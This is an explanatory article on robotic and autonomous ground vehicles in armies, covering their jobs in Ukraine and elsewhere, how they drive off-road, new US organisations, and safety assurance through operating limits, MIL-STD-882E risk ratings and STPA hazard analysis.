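# Robotic and autonomous ground vehicles in armies: safety assurance, testing and operator oversight

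## What armies field and how much the vehicles do on their own

An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle that operates with no one aboard. A soldier may drive it remotely, or its software may drive it while a soldier watches. Bomb-disposal teams have used small remote-controlled robots since the 1970s. Vehicles big enough to haul ammunition or a stretcher stayed mostly experimental until the war in Ukraine, where pilots of small explosive drones now strike the roads behind the front so often that trucks can rarely use them.

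Armies want these vehicles for much the same reason they did a generation ago. In *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the vehicles could save lives by doing some of soldiers' most dangerous work. The committee found no compelling case that they would let an army fight with fewer soldiers, and people still have to load, drive, repair and recover them.

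### The jobs

Resupply is the most common job for UGVs. Trucks bring supplies to a distribution point in the rear, smaller vehicles carry them forward, and soldiers have traditionally carried them the last stretch on foot. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how UGVs were first brought in for that last stretch. The TerMIT, a low tracked carrier from the Ukrainian company Tencore, is typical. Ukraine's Defence Ministry puts the usual load at 200 to 300 kilograms, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026).

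UGVs also carry wounded soldiers back from the front. In March 2026 a Bizon UGV fetched a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk along a route that commanders judged too heavily mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle. The journey was about 12 kilometres each way and took 12 hours. A broken control link during an evacuation leaves a wounded person lying in the open, which is more serious than the possible loss of a load of batteries on a supply run.

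For reconnaissance, armies send vehicles with cameras and other sensors where they would otherwise send a patrol. The Jaguar, which the Israeli army introduced on the Gaza border in 2021, patrols the fence and carries a machine gun. Some vehicles carry a small tethered drone as a lookout. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) has a photo of US soldiers preparing a self-driving vehicle with such a drone at a 2026 exercise in California.

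Mine clearing removes the mines from an area, usually at the engineers' own pace, while breaching opens a lane through mines, ditches and wire so that an attacking force can pass, often under fire. The US Army's M160 is used for clearing. An operator steers it from a safe distance while a spinning drum of chains beats the ground and sets off or smashes the mines.

Fire support means shooting on behalf of other troops. Defense One's *Ukraine isn't just hurling attack drones; they're waging real robot warfare* (2025) shows a Ukrainian assault battalion training with the Rys Pro, a UGV with a machine gun that a soldier operates remotely. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* cites Ukrainian officers who say another armed UGV held a position for 45 days, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours.

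Armed vehicles get the most coverage but account for the smallest share of the work. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of unmanned ground vehicles, about 95 percent of the vehicles' tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 percent are combat.

### Four ways to drive without a crew

How much a vehicle does on its own depends on its mode. One vehicle may have several modes and change between them during a single trip.

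| Mode | What the soldier does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steers, accelerates and brakes continuously while watching the vehicle's cameras | Passes the commands to the motors; may hold a speed or heading |
| Following a leader | Walks or drives ahead, and orders the vehicle to start and stop | Tracks the leader, repeats its path and keeps a set gap |
| Waypoint driving | Marks points on a map, checks the route in advance and starts the run | Steers from one point to the next; may have little ability to avoid obstacles |
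| Supervised autonomy | Sets the destination and limits, watches, and intervenes when necessary | Senses the terrain, works out a path, drives it, and stops or alerts the soldier if it finds none |

Of the ways to control a ground vehicle, teleoperation needs the least capable software and the most reliable link. The soldier sees the camera picture after a short delay and can no longer drive if it freezes. Enemy jamming, bad weather or a hill can interrupt a radio link. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes the usual substitute, a fibre-optic cable that the vehicle unreels behind it. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, but shrapnel or rough ground can cut it, and its length limits the trip. Ukrainian units therefore switch among radio, fibre, aerial relays and Starlink satellite terminals. Makers designed many early vehicles for a control range of two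 to five kilometres, but Bidochko reports supply and evacuation routes of 15 to 20 kilometres. Trips are also slow. The Bizon near Pokrovsk averaged about two kilometres an hour, including stops, so operators can spend many hours watching a video screen.

Following a leader is the easiest kind of self-driving, because the vehicle crosses only ground that the leader has just crossed. But it puts a person in the danger area, unless the leader is itself a UGV. The National Research Council's committee wanted followers to be more reliable than crewed vehicles, which is sensible because a follower that breaks down has nobody aboard to fix it.

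Waypoint driving and supervised autonomy can look identical until something blocks the route. In plain waypoint driving, the vehicle keeps to its path, and the soldier who marked the points is in effect responsible for judging whether the ground is passable. Under supervised autonomy, the software has to detect an obstacle, such as a fallen tree, and then find a way round it or stop. Much of what companies sell as autonomy is closer to waypoint driving. Bidochko finds that most so-called autonomous systems in Ukraine follow set paths or avoid trivial obstacles, while operators make the important decisions.

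The chief executive of Ark Robotics, which makes such systems, estimates that no more than 1 percent of the technological systems in combat are truly autonomous. This is one executive's rough guess, but independent analysts also describe autonomy as limited. RAND says UGVs are mostly remotely operated and have so far been autonomous only in specific tasks. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and finds that partial autonomy has advanced particularly in the air.

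The need for operators limits how much labour the vehicles save. In 2002 the National Research Council expected armies to approach one soldier per UGV in the field only from 2025 onwards. In Ukraine each additional drone still generally needs another operator, not counting mechanics.

### How the software drives off-road

Supervised autonomy depends on a chain of four steps, which the software repeats several times a second.

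Autonomous driving begins with sensors. Cameras record colour and texture, and lidar, a laser scanner, measures distance by timing the return of light pulses. The vehicle works out its position by combining data from a satellite receiver, an inertial sensor that measures turns and accelerations, and counters on the wheels or tracks.

The software builds a terrain map from these readings. It divides the ground around the vehicle into small squares, or cells, and records each cell's height, slope, roughness and estimated surface type, such as grass, gravel or water. It then combines these entries into a penalty per metre, which is low for firm open ground and so high for a wall that no planned path will cross it.

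Next the software searches for the path with the lowest total cost. If a path covers distances d₁, d₂ and so on through cells whose costs per metre are c₁, c₂ and so on, its total is

C = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

For example, the software might assign a penalty of 3 per metre to scrub and 1 per metre to a farm track. The straight route to the next point crosses 40 metres of scrub, for a total of 120. The track goes around the scrub in 70 metres, for a total of 70, so the software selects the track.

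Last, a controller converts the path into steering and speed commands, measures how far the vehicle has drifted from the path, and corrects. A tracked vehicle steers by running one track faster than the other.

Now suppose the map wrongly records the scrub as short grass, with a cost of 1. The straight path then totals 40, and the vehicle drives into whatever the scrub conceals. The path search and the controller have both worked as designed, but neither corrects errors in the map, and there are many opportunities for such errors off-road.

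A self-driving car gets help that open country does not offer: lane markings, kerbs, detailed maps and a surface that engineers built to carry it. An aerial drone mostly crosses empty space, while a UGV has to cross the craters, clay, undergrowth and ruins underneath. Several of the worst difficulties are ones that sensors can barely measure:

- Water hides its own depth. A puddle and a flooded shell crater can look the same to a camera, and lidar does not reliably reach the bottom of muddy water.
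- Vegetation returns laser pulses much as solid objects do. If engineers tune the software to treat every return as solid, the vehicle halts at the edge of a meadow. If they tune it to ignore grass, it may hit the tree stump in the middle.
- Soft soil has no distinctive shape. A clay field has the same height and slope before and after a week of rain, and the difference may appear only when the tracks start to slip.

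Ditches and holes, which engineers call negative obstacles, are hard to detect from a distance because of simple geometry. For a sensor 1.5 metres above flat ground, a rock one metre high and 20 metres away takes up almost 3 degrees of the vertical view, while a ditch one metre wide at the same distance takes up about 0.2 degrees. The sensor can view only the top 7.5 centimetres of the ditch's far wall, so it cannot distinguish a shallow rut from a trench. At 10 metres the ditch appears nearly four times as large, but the vehicle has half the distance in which to stop.

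In 2002 a National Research Council committee judged that no system could reliably detect negative obstacles, such as ditches. It saw no evidence that the perception systems of the time could support useful cross-country driving at tactical speed in combat. Sensors and terrain recognition have improved greatly since then, partly through RACER, a fast off-road driving programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. But ditches are still physically hard to see in time, so vehicles have to limit their speed.

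### Vehicles in service in late 2026

Ukraine uses UGVs on a scale that no other army has demonstrated, and Kuzio calls it the world leader in the field (*Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, 2026). The Defence Ministry counted a record 31,398 completed missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). According to the ministry's latest figure for vehicles, from July, it had contracted more than 22,000 since the start of the year, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025.

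Neither figure gives the size of the fleet. Vehicles under contract may not have been delivered, and those in service do not last long. Tencore's chief executive said in late 2025 that one brigade had reported losing two to five a day. The mission count comes from e-points, a scheme in which units log each successful mission and earn credit towards new equipment. Units therefore have a good reason to log every success, but the total does not show how many vehicles set out and never arrived, which a safety engineer would want to know first.

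The number of Ukrainian units with UGVs rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026, according to Bidochko. The 3rd Assault Brigade's monthly robotic deliveries grew from 30 tons to 300 in the year to January. More than 200 manufacturers supply the vehicles, but Ukraine did not begin tendering for logistics and strike UGVs against ministry specifications until August 2026, as Mukhina (2026) reported in *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications*. Written specifications matter for assurance as well as price because they give testers requirements to check the vehicles against.

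Russia also uses UGVs in combat, but in smaller numbers. Bidochko counts at least 32 documented Russian models, at least 20 of which have confirmed combat use. The Kurier and the Depesha are among the best known. One study, reported in Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet*, estimated that UGVs handled about 0.2 percent of Russian logistics by volume. The study found that most lacked armour and had limited battery range and poor thermal cameras.

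Loss figures suggest wider use but are hard to interpret. Ukraine claims to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 alone, but its General Staff's separate tally since 2022 stood at only 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). A hit does not always destroy a vehicle, which may explain part of the gap. Both numbers come from Russia's enemy and show little more than that the vehicles now number in the thousands.

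Israel regularly uses UGVs. Besides the Jaguar, its army has used remote-controlled armoured bulldozers in Gaza to clear routes and demolish buildings. European armies have mostly experimented with UGVs. The Dutch army took armed THeMIS vehicles, tracked carriers from the Estonian company Milrem Robotics, to Lithuania for trials in 2022. Bidochko is still urging NATO's smaller eastern members to write robotic resupply into their doctrine. China displayed several types of UGV at its Beijing parade in September 2025, but a parade is weak evidence of what ordinary units have or how well the vehicles work.

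### American prototypes

The US Army has no comparable fleet. Its best-known recent attempt at a fighting UGV, the Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, was meant to give armoured brigades uncrewed vehicles. Soldiers in a crewed control vehicle would send them ahead to scout, so that first contact with the enemy would endanger a machine rather than a crew. In 2023 the Army hired four companies to build prototypes of a light version, but its leaders halted the programme in 2025, before production.

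Bidochko attributes the stall to cost or survivability, and each problem makes the other worse. Losing an expensive vehicle to a cheap explosive drone is a bad trade, and armour that might save the vehicle adds weight and raises its price further. American soldiers doubted the survivability of UGVs as early as 2002, when the Army hoped to include them in Future Combat Systems, a family of networked vehicles that it later cancelled. Ukraine has instead relied largely on light vehicles that units expect to lose and can replace quickly.

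American effort has since moved towards engineering and supply. In July 2026 the Army chose Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI for its Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability, as Defense Daily reported in *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts*. The companies are to build prototypes that can breach minefields and complex obstacles under enemy observation and fire, with their controllers out of sight. The Army plans to assess the unit in early 2027, according to Military Times. Breaching is hard for the driving software because the vehicles must cross ground already torn up by shells and ditches. Errors also have wider consequences than in resupply, where a failed carrier loses its load, because a missed mine endangers the crews who follow.

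The Army picked five companies to work on UGVs for supply under Project Sustainment: AM General, American Rheinmetall, Carnegie Robotics, HDT Robotics and Stratom. It also chose Carnegie Robotics to fit self-driving equipment to heavy logistics trucks. It aims to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027, roughly spring 2027, as Defense Daily reported in *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*.

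*How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War* (Forecast International, 2026) reports that Overland AI took two of its self-driving ULTRA vehicles to African Lion 2026, a large exercise under US Africa Command, where they worked alongside American troops. The Pentagon also planned a joint demonstration, GroundBreaker 1, in North Dakota for mid-October. Engineers can learn from soldiers at such events, but a vehicle's presence there does not mean that an army has put it into service.

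Spending is also modest. The Pentagon committed a little over $115 million to ground robots in 2026, according to *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* (2026), published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. The outlet notes that the American vehicles are more complex than those Ukraine orders by the thousand.

### New American organisations

In 2026 the Pentagon and the Army also changed who buys UGVs and who decides whether they are ready. At the start of the year, the main Army body was a new acquisition office, Capability Program Executive Mission Autonomy. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a February briefing, pairs the office's mission teams with combat divisions. The reconnaissance and breaching team works with the 1st Cavalry Division, and the resupply and casualty evacuation team works with the 25th Infantry Division.

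On 29 June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems above the services. The manager reports to the deputy secretary and covers air, sea and ground systems, except for the largest acquisition programmes. The office decides whether a programme may advance through development, can order the services to move money, and can stop any system from reaching the field (Military Times, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, 2026). It also sets joint technical standards (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs*).

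Giving a single official the power to stop a vehicle could improve safety if the evidence comes from someone independent, but less independent evidence is now available. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30 in 2025, and government auditors found that it now monitors only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track buying route.

On 1 October the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. The acting chief of staff then formed it by renaming an existing command and adding several research and analysis bodies, with a three-star general in charge, as Defense Daily reported in *LaNeve Redesignates Army's FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command*. Its first projects include trials of an autonomous breaching company and an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company. Telle also ordered a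 separate acquisition office for autonomy, but did not decide whether the Mission Autonomy office would move under it. He told the Army to prioritise fielding several types of system, including combat vehicles and breaching systems, by fiscal 2028.

Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, is still a plan. It would be a four-star headquarters for all the services, with its own budget and authority to buy equipment. Those powers require an act of Congress, and the Pentagon hopes to establish the command by 1 October 2027, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Military Times, 2026).

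### From design to combat use

A vehicle has to go through much the same work before soldiers can rely on it, however an army is organised. In an invented example with illustrative numbers, an infantry battalion wants a UGV for resupply. The vehicle runs on tracks, carries 300 kilograms, reaches 15 kilometres an hour and serves a company 10 kilometres from the nearest safe road. It drives itself along most of the route while a soldier supervises, and the soldier teleoperates it near people.

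1. Engineers and soldiers write down its operating limits, such as the slope, water depth and speed for which they want approval, and search for the hazards within them.
2. Designers decide what the vehicle does when something fails, including when the link to its operator breaks.
3. If the battalion later wants a gun on it, designers add controls that govern who can fire and when.
4. Testers run it in simulation, then on closed ground with a safety observer, and then with ordinary soldiers.
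5. Analysts work out whether the tests amount to enough evidence, and which ones to repeat after a software change.
6. A named official reviews the remaining risk and either accepts it or sends the vehicle back.
7. Soldiers learn to supervise the vehicle, and commanders decide how many each of them can watch.
8. Units take it into combat and report its failures to the engineers, who revise the limits.

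Ukraine compresses this sequence. Brave1, its state defence-technology cluster, tests vehicles in conditions as close to combat as it can arrange. But Bidochko reports that vehicles that perform well on the range often first encounter their hardest terrain at the front, and then need local modifications.

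## Setting operating limits and finding the hazards

When soldiers and engineers specify the battalion's resupply vehicle, they ask for a larger load over a shorter route than they first had in mind: 500 kilograms of supplies along 5 kilometres of dirt track, at up to 5 metres per second (18 kilometres an hour). These figures, like all the others in the example, are illustrative. One soldier, the operator, still supervises the vehicle along the track and drives it remotely at both ends, where people load and unload it. Soldiers also walk along the track, and when a drone appears they may lie flat in the grass on or beside the track.

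### Operating limits

An approval never covers everything a vehicle can physically do. The operating limits describe the terrain, weather, speed, communications and nearby people that it does cover. For the resupply vehicle they might look like this (all values illustrative):

| Condition | Limit | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Up to 500 kg of supplies; no passengers or casualties | Soldiers at the loading point |
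| Route | One surveyed dirt track, 5 km long | Operator before the run; the vehicle's positioning system during it |
| Speed | Up to 5 m/s; 1.5 m/s within 100 m of either end | Driving software |
| Slope | Up to 15° uphill or downhill, 8° sideways | The vehicle's tilt sensor |
| Water | Up to 30 cm deep, at known fords only | Soldiers who measure the fords that day |
| Vegetation | Grass up to 20 cm high on the track and for 1 m on each side | The last patrol to walk the route |
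| Visibility | At least 50 m, in daylight | Operator |
| Radio link | Delay of no more than 0.5 seconds | The vehicle's radio |
| People | Soldiers who know about the vehicle; no civilians on the track | The company at the far end |

A limit protects people only if someone can tell when the vehicle has reached it, so the right-hand column is necessary, though easy to leave out. The vehicle can measure its own speed, tilt and radio delay. It can't reliably measure the height of grass or detect that a farmer has returned to his field, so those limits depend on soldiers reporting what they see. Conditions may also change within hours, as when a shallow ford becomes too deep to cross.

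The speed limit depends on how far the vehicle travels before it stops. For a speed v, a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a

Suppose the software needs half a second to recognise a person and apply the brakes, and the vehicle then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second on wet earth. From 5 metres per second, it travels 2.5 metres before the brakes act and 5 metres while braking, a total of 7.5 metres. If the operator has to spot the person and press stop, the delay grows to about 2 seconds, including the radio delay, and the vehicle needs about 15 metres to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, the software can stop it in 1.2 metres, which is why the limits set a very low speed at both ends.

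### Making a requirement testable

In its first draft, the battalion requires a vehicle that "avoids obstacles". Testers could not pass or fail a vehicle on this requirement because it leaves open whether tall grass is an obstacle, whether avoiding means stopping or steering round, and how much room a person needs. A vehicle that stopped at every small plant would meet the requirement, and one that brushed past a kneeling soldier arguably would too.

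The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, issued in September 2025 mainly for government test teams, uses the same sort of requirement to show how drafting goes wrong. In its example, systems engineers want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. If they know little about autonomy, they may write detailed rules that contradict one another, such as a ban on touching objects and an order to grasp the tool. Listing the things to avoid doesn't work either, because the arm will eventually encounter something that nobody listed. The engineers may also remove everything that looks untestable, which leaves a requirement too general for the designer to build from.

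The Department of Defense advises drafters to state what the system must do and usually to leave out how, to set measurable goals, and to record the conditions they assume. The battalion's engineers follow that advice and replace "avoids obstacles" with this:

> Within the operating limits, at any speed up to 5 m/s, the vehicle stops at least 2 metres short of any person standing, kneeling or lying still on the track or within 1 metre of its edge.

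The vehicle must stop at least 2 metres from a prone person. A tester can check this by laying a dummy in the grass, running the vehicle towards it and measuring the gap. Since the vehicle needs 7.5 metres to stop, the designers also know that its software must recognise a prone person from at least 9.5 metres away. They can use lidar, thermal cameras or both. The team still has to set a pass mark, which depends partly on how many trials it can run.

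A vehicle could meet this requirement by hardly moving. The engineers therefore add a second requirement, that it make no more than one needless stop per kilometre in grass within the limit. More sensitive detection makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder, so testers have to check both with the same software and settings. Otherwise a developer could pass one test with cautious settings and the other with bold ones.

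Neither requirement covers a soldier who runs onto the track 5 metres ahead of a vehicle that needs 7.5 metres to stop. Braking alone can't prevent that collision, so the team has to record it as a separate hazard. The Department of Defense points out that the people who write requirements cannot know every situation the system will meet, and that a behaviour that is right in one situation may be wrong in another. For example, a vehicle should stop for a person on a quiet track, but if it stops beside a group of soldiers during a drone attack, it may draw the next drone onto them.

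### Who carries the risk

A truck driver who saw a pair of boots sticking out of the grass would brake without needing a written requirement to do so. Without a driver, the designers have to supply that judgement in advance. The Department of Defense argues that autonomy therefore shifts safety responsibility and risk from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Operators learn to avoid danger over many years, and building that knowledge into a machine is a huge job. Even with highly trained operators, accidents kill people in the US military every year. In surveys at a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems, safety ranked as the most critical challenge.

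The claim is more convincing about responsibility than about danger. If the software misses a man in the grass, the designer has made the mistake, but the man gets hurt. The Department of Defense warns elsewhere in the same guidebook that inadequate testing shifts risk onto the end users. Under supervised autonomy, the operator also keeps some responsibility but has less chance than a driver to act on it. An operator who needs 15 metres to stop the vehicle and first notices the man's boots at 10 metres can't prevent the accident.

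According to the guidebook, teams commonly make matters worse by fixing safety problems only after a failure, adding safety monitors after the design is finished, or saving time with off-the-shelf software that has little evidence of being safe. No number of successful trips can prove that a vehicle is safe, because that would require proving that hazards are absent. Engineers therefore search for hazards systematically on paper as well as on the test range.

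### The military standard for system safety

American military programmes manage hazards under a standard called MIL-STD-882. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) is the E edition. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the amended version now in force, MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. The update was intended to include the reduction of civilian harm in safety reviews of future weapons.

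The Pentagon may replace MIL-STD-882E. Two of its engineering officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), reported in the briefing *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The options included revising it, or cancelling it and adopting a non-government standard. An edition F would appear only if a joint working group recommended it and the Pentagon's standardization council approved. A standards catalogue still listed 882E Change 1 as current in June 2026, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) cited 882E in safety rules dated 1 May.

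The process has eight steps. The programme writes down its approach to safety, identifies the hazards and rates the risk of each. It then lists ways to reduce the risk, puts the chosen ones in place and checks that they work. An official with the right authority accepts whatever risk remains, and the programme keeps watching for new hazards as long as the system is in service. The programme tracks each hazard in a log throughout the process.

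To rate a hazard, engineers first ask how bad the resulting accident could be. The 2012 text has four severity categories, which also cover environmental damage:

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
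| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury that costs no working day | Less than $100,000 |

They then estimate how likely the accident is and look up the combination in a matrix. The standard describes each probability level in words and gives example figures. The left-hand column shows these figures as the chance that the accident happens during one vehicle's life.

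| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

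A hazard that could kill someone never falls below medium risk unless the designers remove it, in which case the standard assigns it a sixth probability level, "eliminated". Training, warnings and protective clothing are never enough to put a hazard in that level. The levels also cover unequal ranges. "Remote" spans a factor of a thousand, so a vehicle with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing somebody gets the same rating as one with a 1 in 900,000 chance.

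The rating determines who may accept the risk. Under long-standing Pentagon acquisition policy, a programme's manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks go to the service's top acquisition official. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree. All this must happen before anyone is exposed to the hazard, so a trial with soldiers may need its own acceptance. The Air Force renamed its program executive officers portfolio acquisition executives from 4 July 2026, according to *New Defense Acquisition Memorandums Address Industrial Base Reform*, so an older safety plan may name a post that no longer exists.

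### Rating the soldier in the grass

Suppose the resupply vehicle runs over a soldier lying in the grass. A loaded vehicle could easily kill him, so the severity is catastrophic. The probability takes more work. The engineers might start with these illustrative figures:

- On 1 trip in 1,000, a soldier is lying in the vehicle's path.
- The software fails to recognise 1 in 100 such soldiers in time.
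- When the software fails, the operator also fails to stop the vehicle half the time.

The chance of a fatal accident on one trip is then

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.000005

or 1 in 200,000. If the vehicle makes 1,000 trips in its life, the chance comes to about 1 in 200. That is occasional, and the risk is high.

The result depends heavily on assumptions that have little to do with the vehicle's design. If the vehicle survives only 20 trips, which is plausible where drones attack supply vehicles, the chance of the accident over its life drops to 1 in 10,000. The accident is then rated remote and the risk only serious, so a less senior official can accept it. But a battalion that uses up 50 such vehicles still makes 1,000 trips, and its soldiers are in the same danger as before. The standard also describes the probability levels for a whole fleet. For vehicles that a unit expects to lose, a rating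 per fleet or per trip makes more sense. Whichever rating they use, programmes must document their numerical definitions.

To reduce the risk, the Department of Defense tells programmes to work down a list that begins with the most effective kind of measure:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design. The battalion could give the vehicle a track that nobody walks on, if it has one to spare.
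2. Change the design to make the accident rarer or less severe. At 2 metres per second the vehicle stops in 1.8 metres, but even without stops the trip takes 42 minutes instead of 17, which gives drone pilots longer to find it.
3. Add engineered safety features, such as a thermal camera or a separate runtime monitor that can apply the brakes.
4. Add warning devices. A horn would alert the soldier, and possibly the enemy.
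5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The company could tell its soldiers to stay off the track.

Programmes should avoid relying on the last kind of measure alone for hazards that could kill or seriously injure, because a soldier under attack will lie down wherever he is.

### More authority for software, more checking

Engineers can use records of similar hoses to estimate how often a brake hose will burst, but they have no such records for software. The Department of Defense calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. The standard instead requires more checking the more control the software has. The right-hand column shows what it requires when an error could kill.

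| Software control category | What the software does | Work required if an error could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can detect an error and step in safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but independent safeguards have time to step in; or shows information on which an operator must act at once | Same as for category 1 |
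| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but safety does not depend on the operator's response | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls anything dangerous nor provides safety information | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the category |

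Software counts as "autonomous" here only if nothing can intervene in time, even when an operator is watching closely. If the operator can't make out a prone soldier until the vehicle is 10 metres away and needs 15 metres to stop, the driving software belongs in category 1 for this hazard. An independent monitor that can brake in time would move it to category 2. This would make the vehicle safer, but the standard requires the same checking for both categories when an error could kill. The software behind the operator's video screen probably belongs in category 2 as well, since a frozen picture could prevent the operator from stopping the vehicle.

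If a programme skips the work required for categories 1 and 2 on a potentially fatal hazard, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. This is a useful incentive to do the work, but the work suits conventional software better than learned software. Engineers can read the code of a braking routine and see when it brakes. The behaviour of a neural network that recognises people depends on millions of numbers set during training, and reading the code around them reveals little about which soldiers the network will fail to detect.

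The standard also leaves programmes considerable freedom in how they reduce risk. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, suggest borrowing safety measures and analyses from the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic systems. However, the two standards' risk levels don't correspond directly, and the car standard covers a narrower range of hazards.

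### Why a perception error is hard to count

The earlier calculation depends heavily on the figure of 1 missed soldier in 100. If the software missed 1 in 1,000, the risk would fall from high to serious. To reach the "improbable" level, it could miss no more than about 1 in 500,000. No army will run half a million trials with dummies in the grass to check that rate, and the number of trials is only part of the problem.

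A miss rate depends on both the software and the test conditions. Tests with dummies in short grass at midday are weak evidence of how well the software will detect a man in wet camouflage at dusk. Errors can also repeat across vehicles. A worn brake affects one vehicle, but a network that can't recognise a person lying with his feet towards it may miss every soldier in that position, on every vehicle that runs the same software. The next software version may miss people in different situations.

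The calculation also assumed that the operator catches half of the software's mistakes. But the operator sees the same grass through the same cameras, and the soldiers the software misses are likely to be the hardest to see. The operator may miss nearly all of them too, which would nearly double the probability.

### Looking for unsafe commands

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts treat safety as a problem of control and look for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, whether or not anything has broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method with colleagues for complex systems, in which accidents can kill people even when every part works as designed.

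Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as a soldier's death, and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a control loop. In the resupply vehicle, the operator orders the vehicle to start, stop, resume or change speed. These orders reach the driving software by radio after a short delay. The software combines them with its terrain map and sends steering, speed and brake commands to the vehicle's motors. The vehicle's sensors update the map, and the radio carries video, position and alerts back to the operator, who also receives voice messages from the company. Both the operator and the software may therefore act on information about the track that is out of date or wrong.

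Next the analysts go through every command in the loop. In the guidebook, the Department of Defense lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. For the resupply vehicle, three unsafe commands are:

1. The driving software does not order the brakes on when a person is lying in the path.
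2. The operator orders the vehicle to resume while a soldier is still unloading it, out of view of the cameras.
3. The operator orders a stop too late for the vehicle to halt before it reaches a person.

Designers can turn each hazard into a rule for the vehicle. For the resume order, the rule might be that the vehicle stays put until a soldier beside it presses a button to confirm that everyone is clear. A team that looked only for broken parts could easily overlook this hazard, because the radio, software and motors all work correctly.

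### The same soldier, analysed with STPA

In the last step the analysts ask how each unsafe command could come about. For the soldier in the grass, they want to know why the software would fail to brake although the sensors, computer and brakes all work. They might come up with these scenarios:

- The laser returns from his back blend into those from the grass, and the terrain map records low vegetation.
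- The developers trained the software mostly on pictures of people standing up.
- The software recognises him for an instant, loses him behind a tuft, and discards the detection as noise.
- After complaints about needless stops, an engineer made the software less sensitive in grass, and nobody repeated the tests with prone dummies.
- A drone appears. The soldiers lie down, and the operator orders full speed to get the vehicle out of danger.

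The last scenario exposes a flaw in the probability calculation, which used an average chance that a soldier is lying in the path and assumed it was independent of how the vehicle is being driven. The two are linked, because soldiers drop to the ground when the operator has the most reason to hurry and the least attention to spare. An engineer filling in the risk matrix could have noticed this link, but nothing in the matrix prompts the engineer to look for it.

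Some evidence suggests that STPA finds things other reviews miss. The Department of Defense reports a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. A team of experts analysed the aircraft after it had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before its flight tests. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. In some cases it was unclear how control should pass between the human and the software, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might have been unsafe. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single aircraft, and a second review by other experts using a different method might also have found problems.

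STPA has a serious gap of its own, because it doesn't produce probabilities or severities. It doesn't rank its scenarios, though some may happen every week and others may never happen. The results also depend heavily on who does the analysis. If nobody on the team has seen how soldiers behave when a drone is overhead, the team will probably miss the last scenario.

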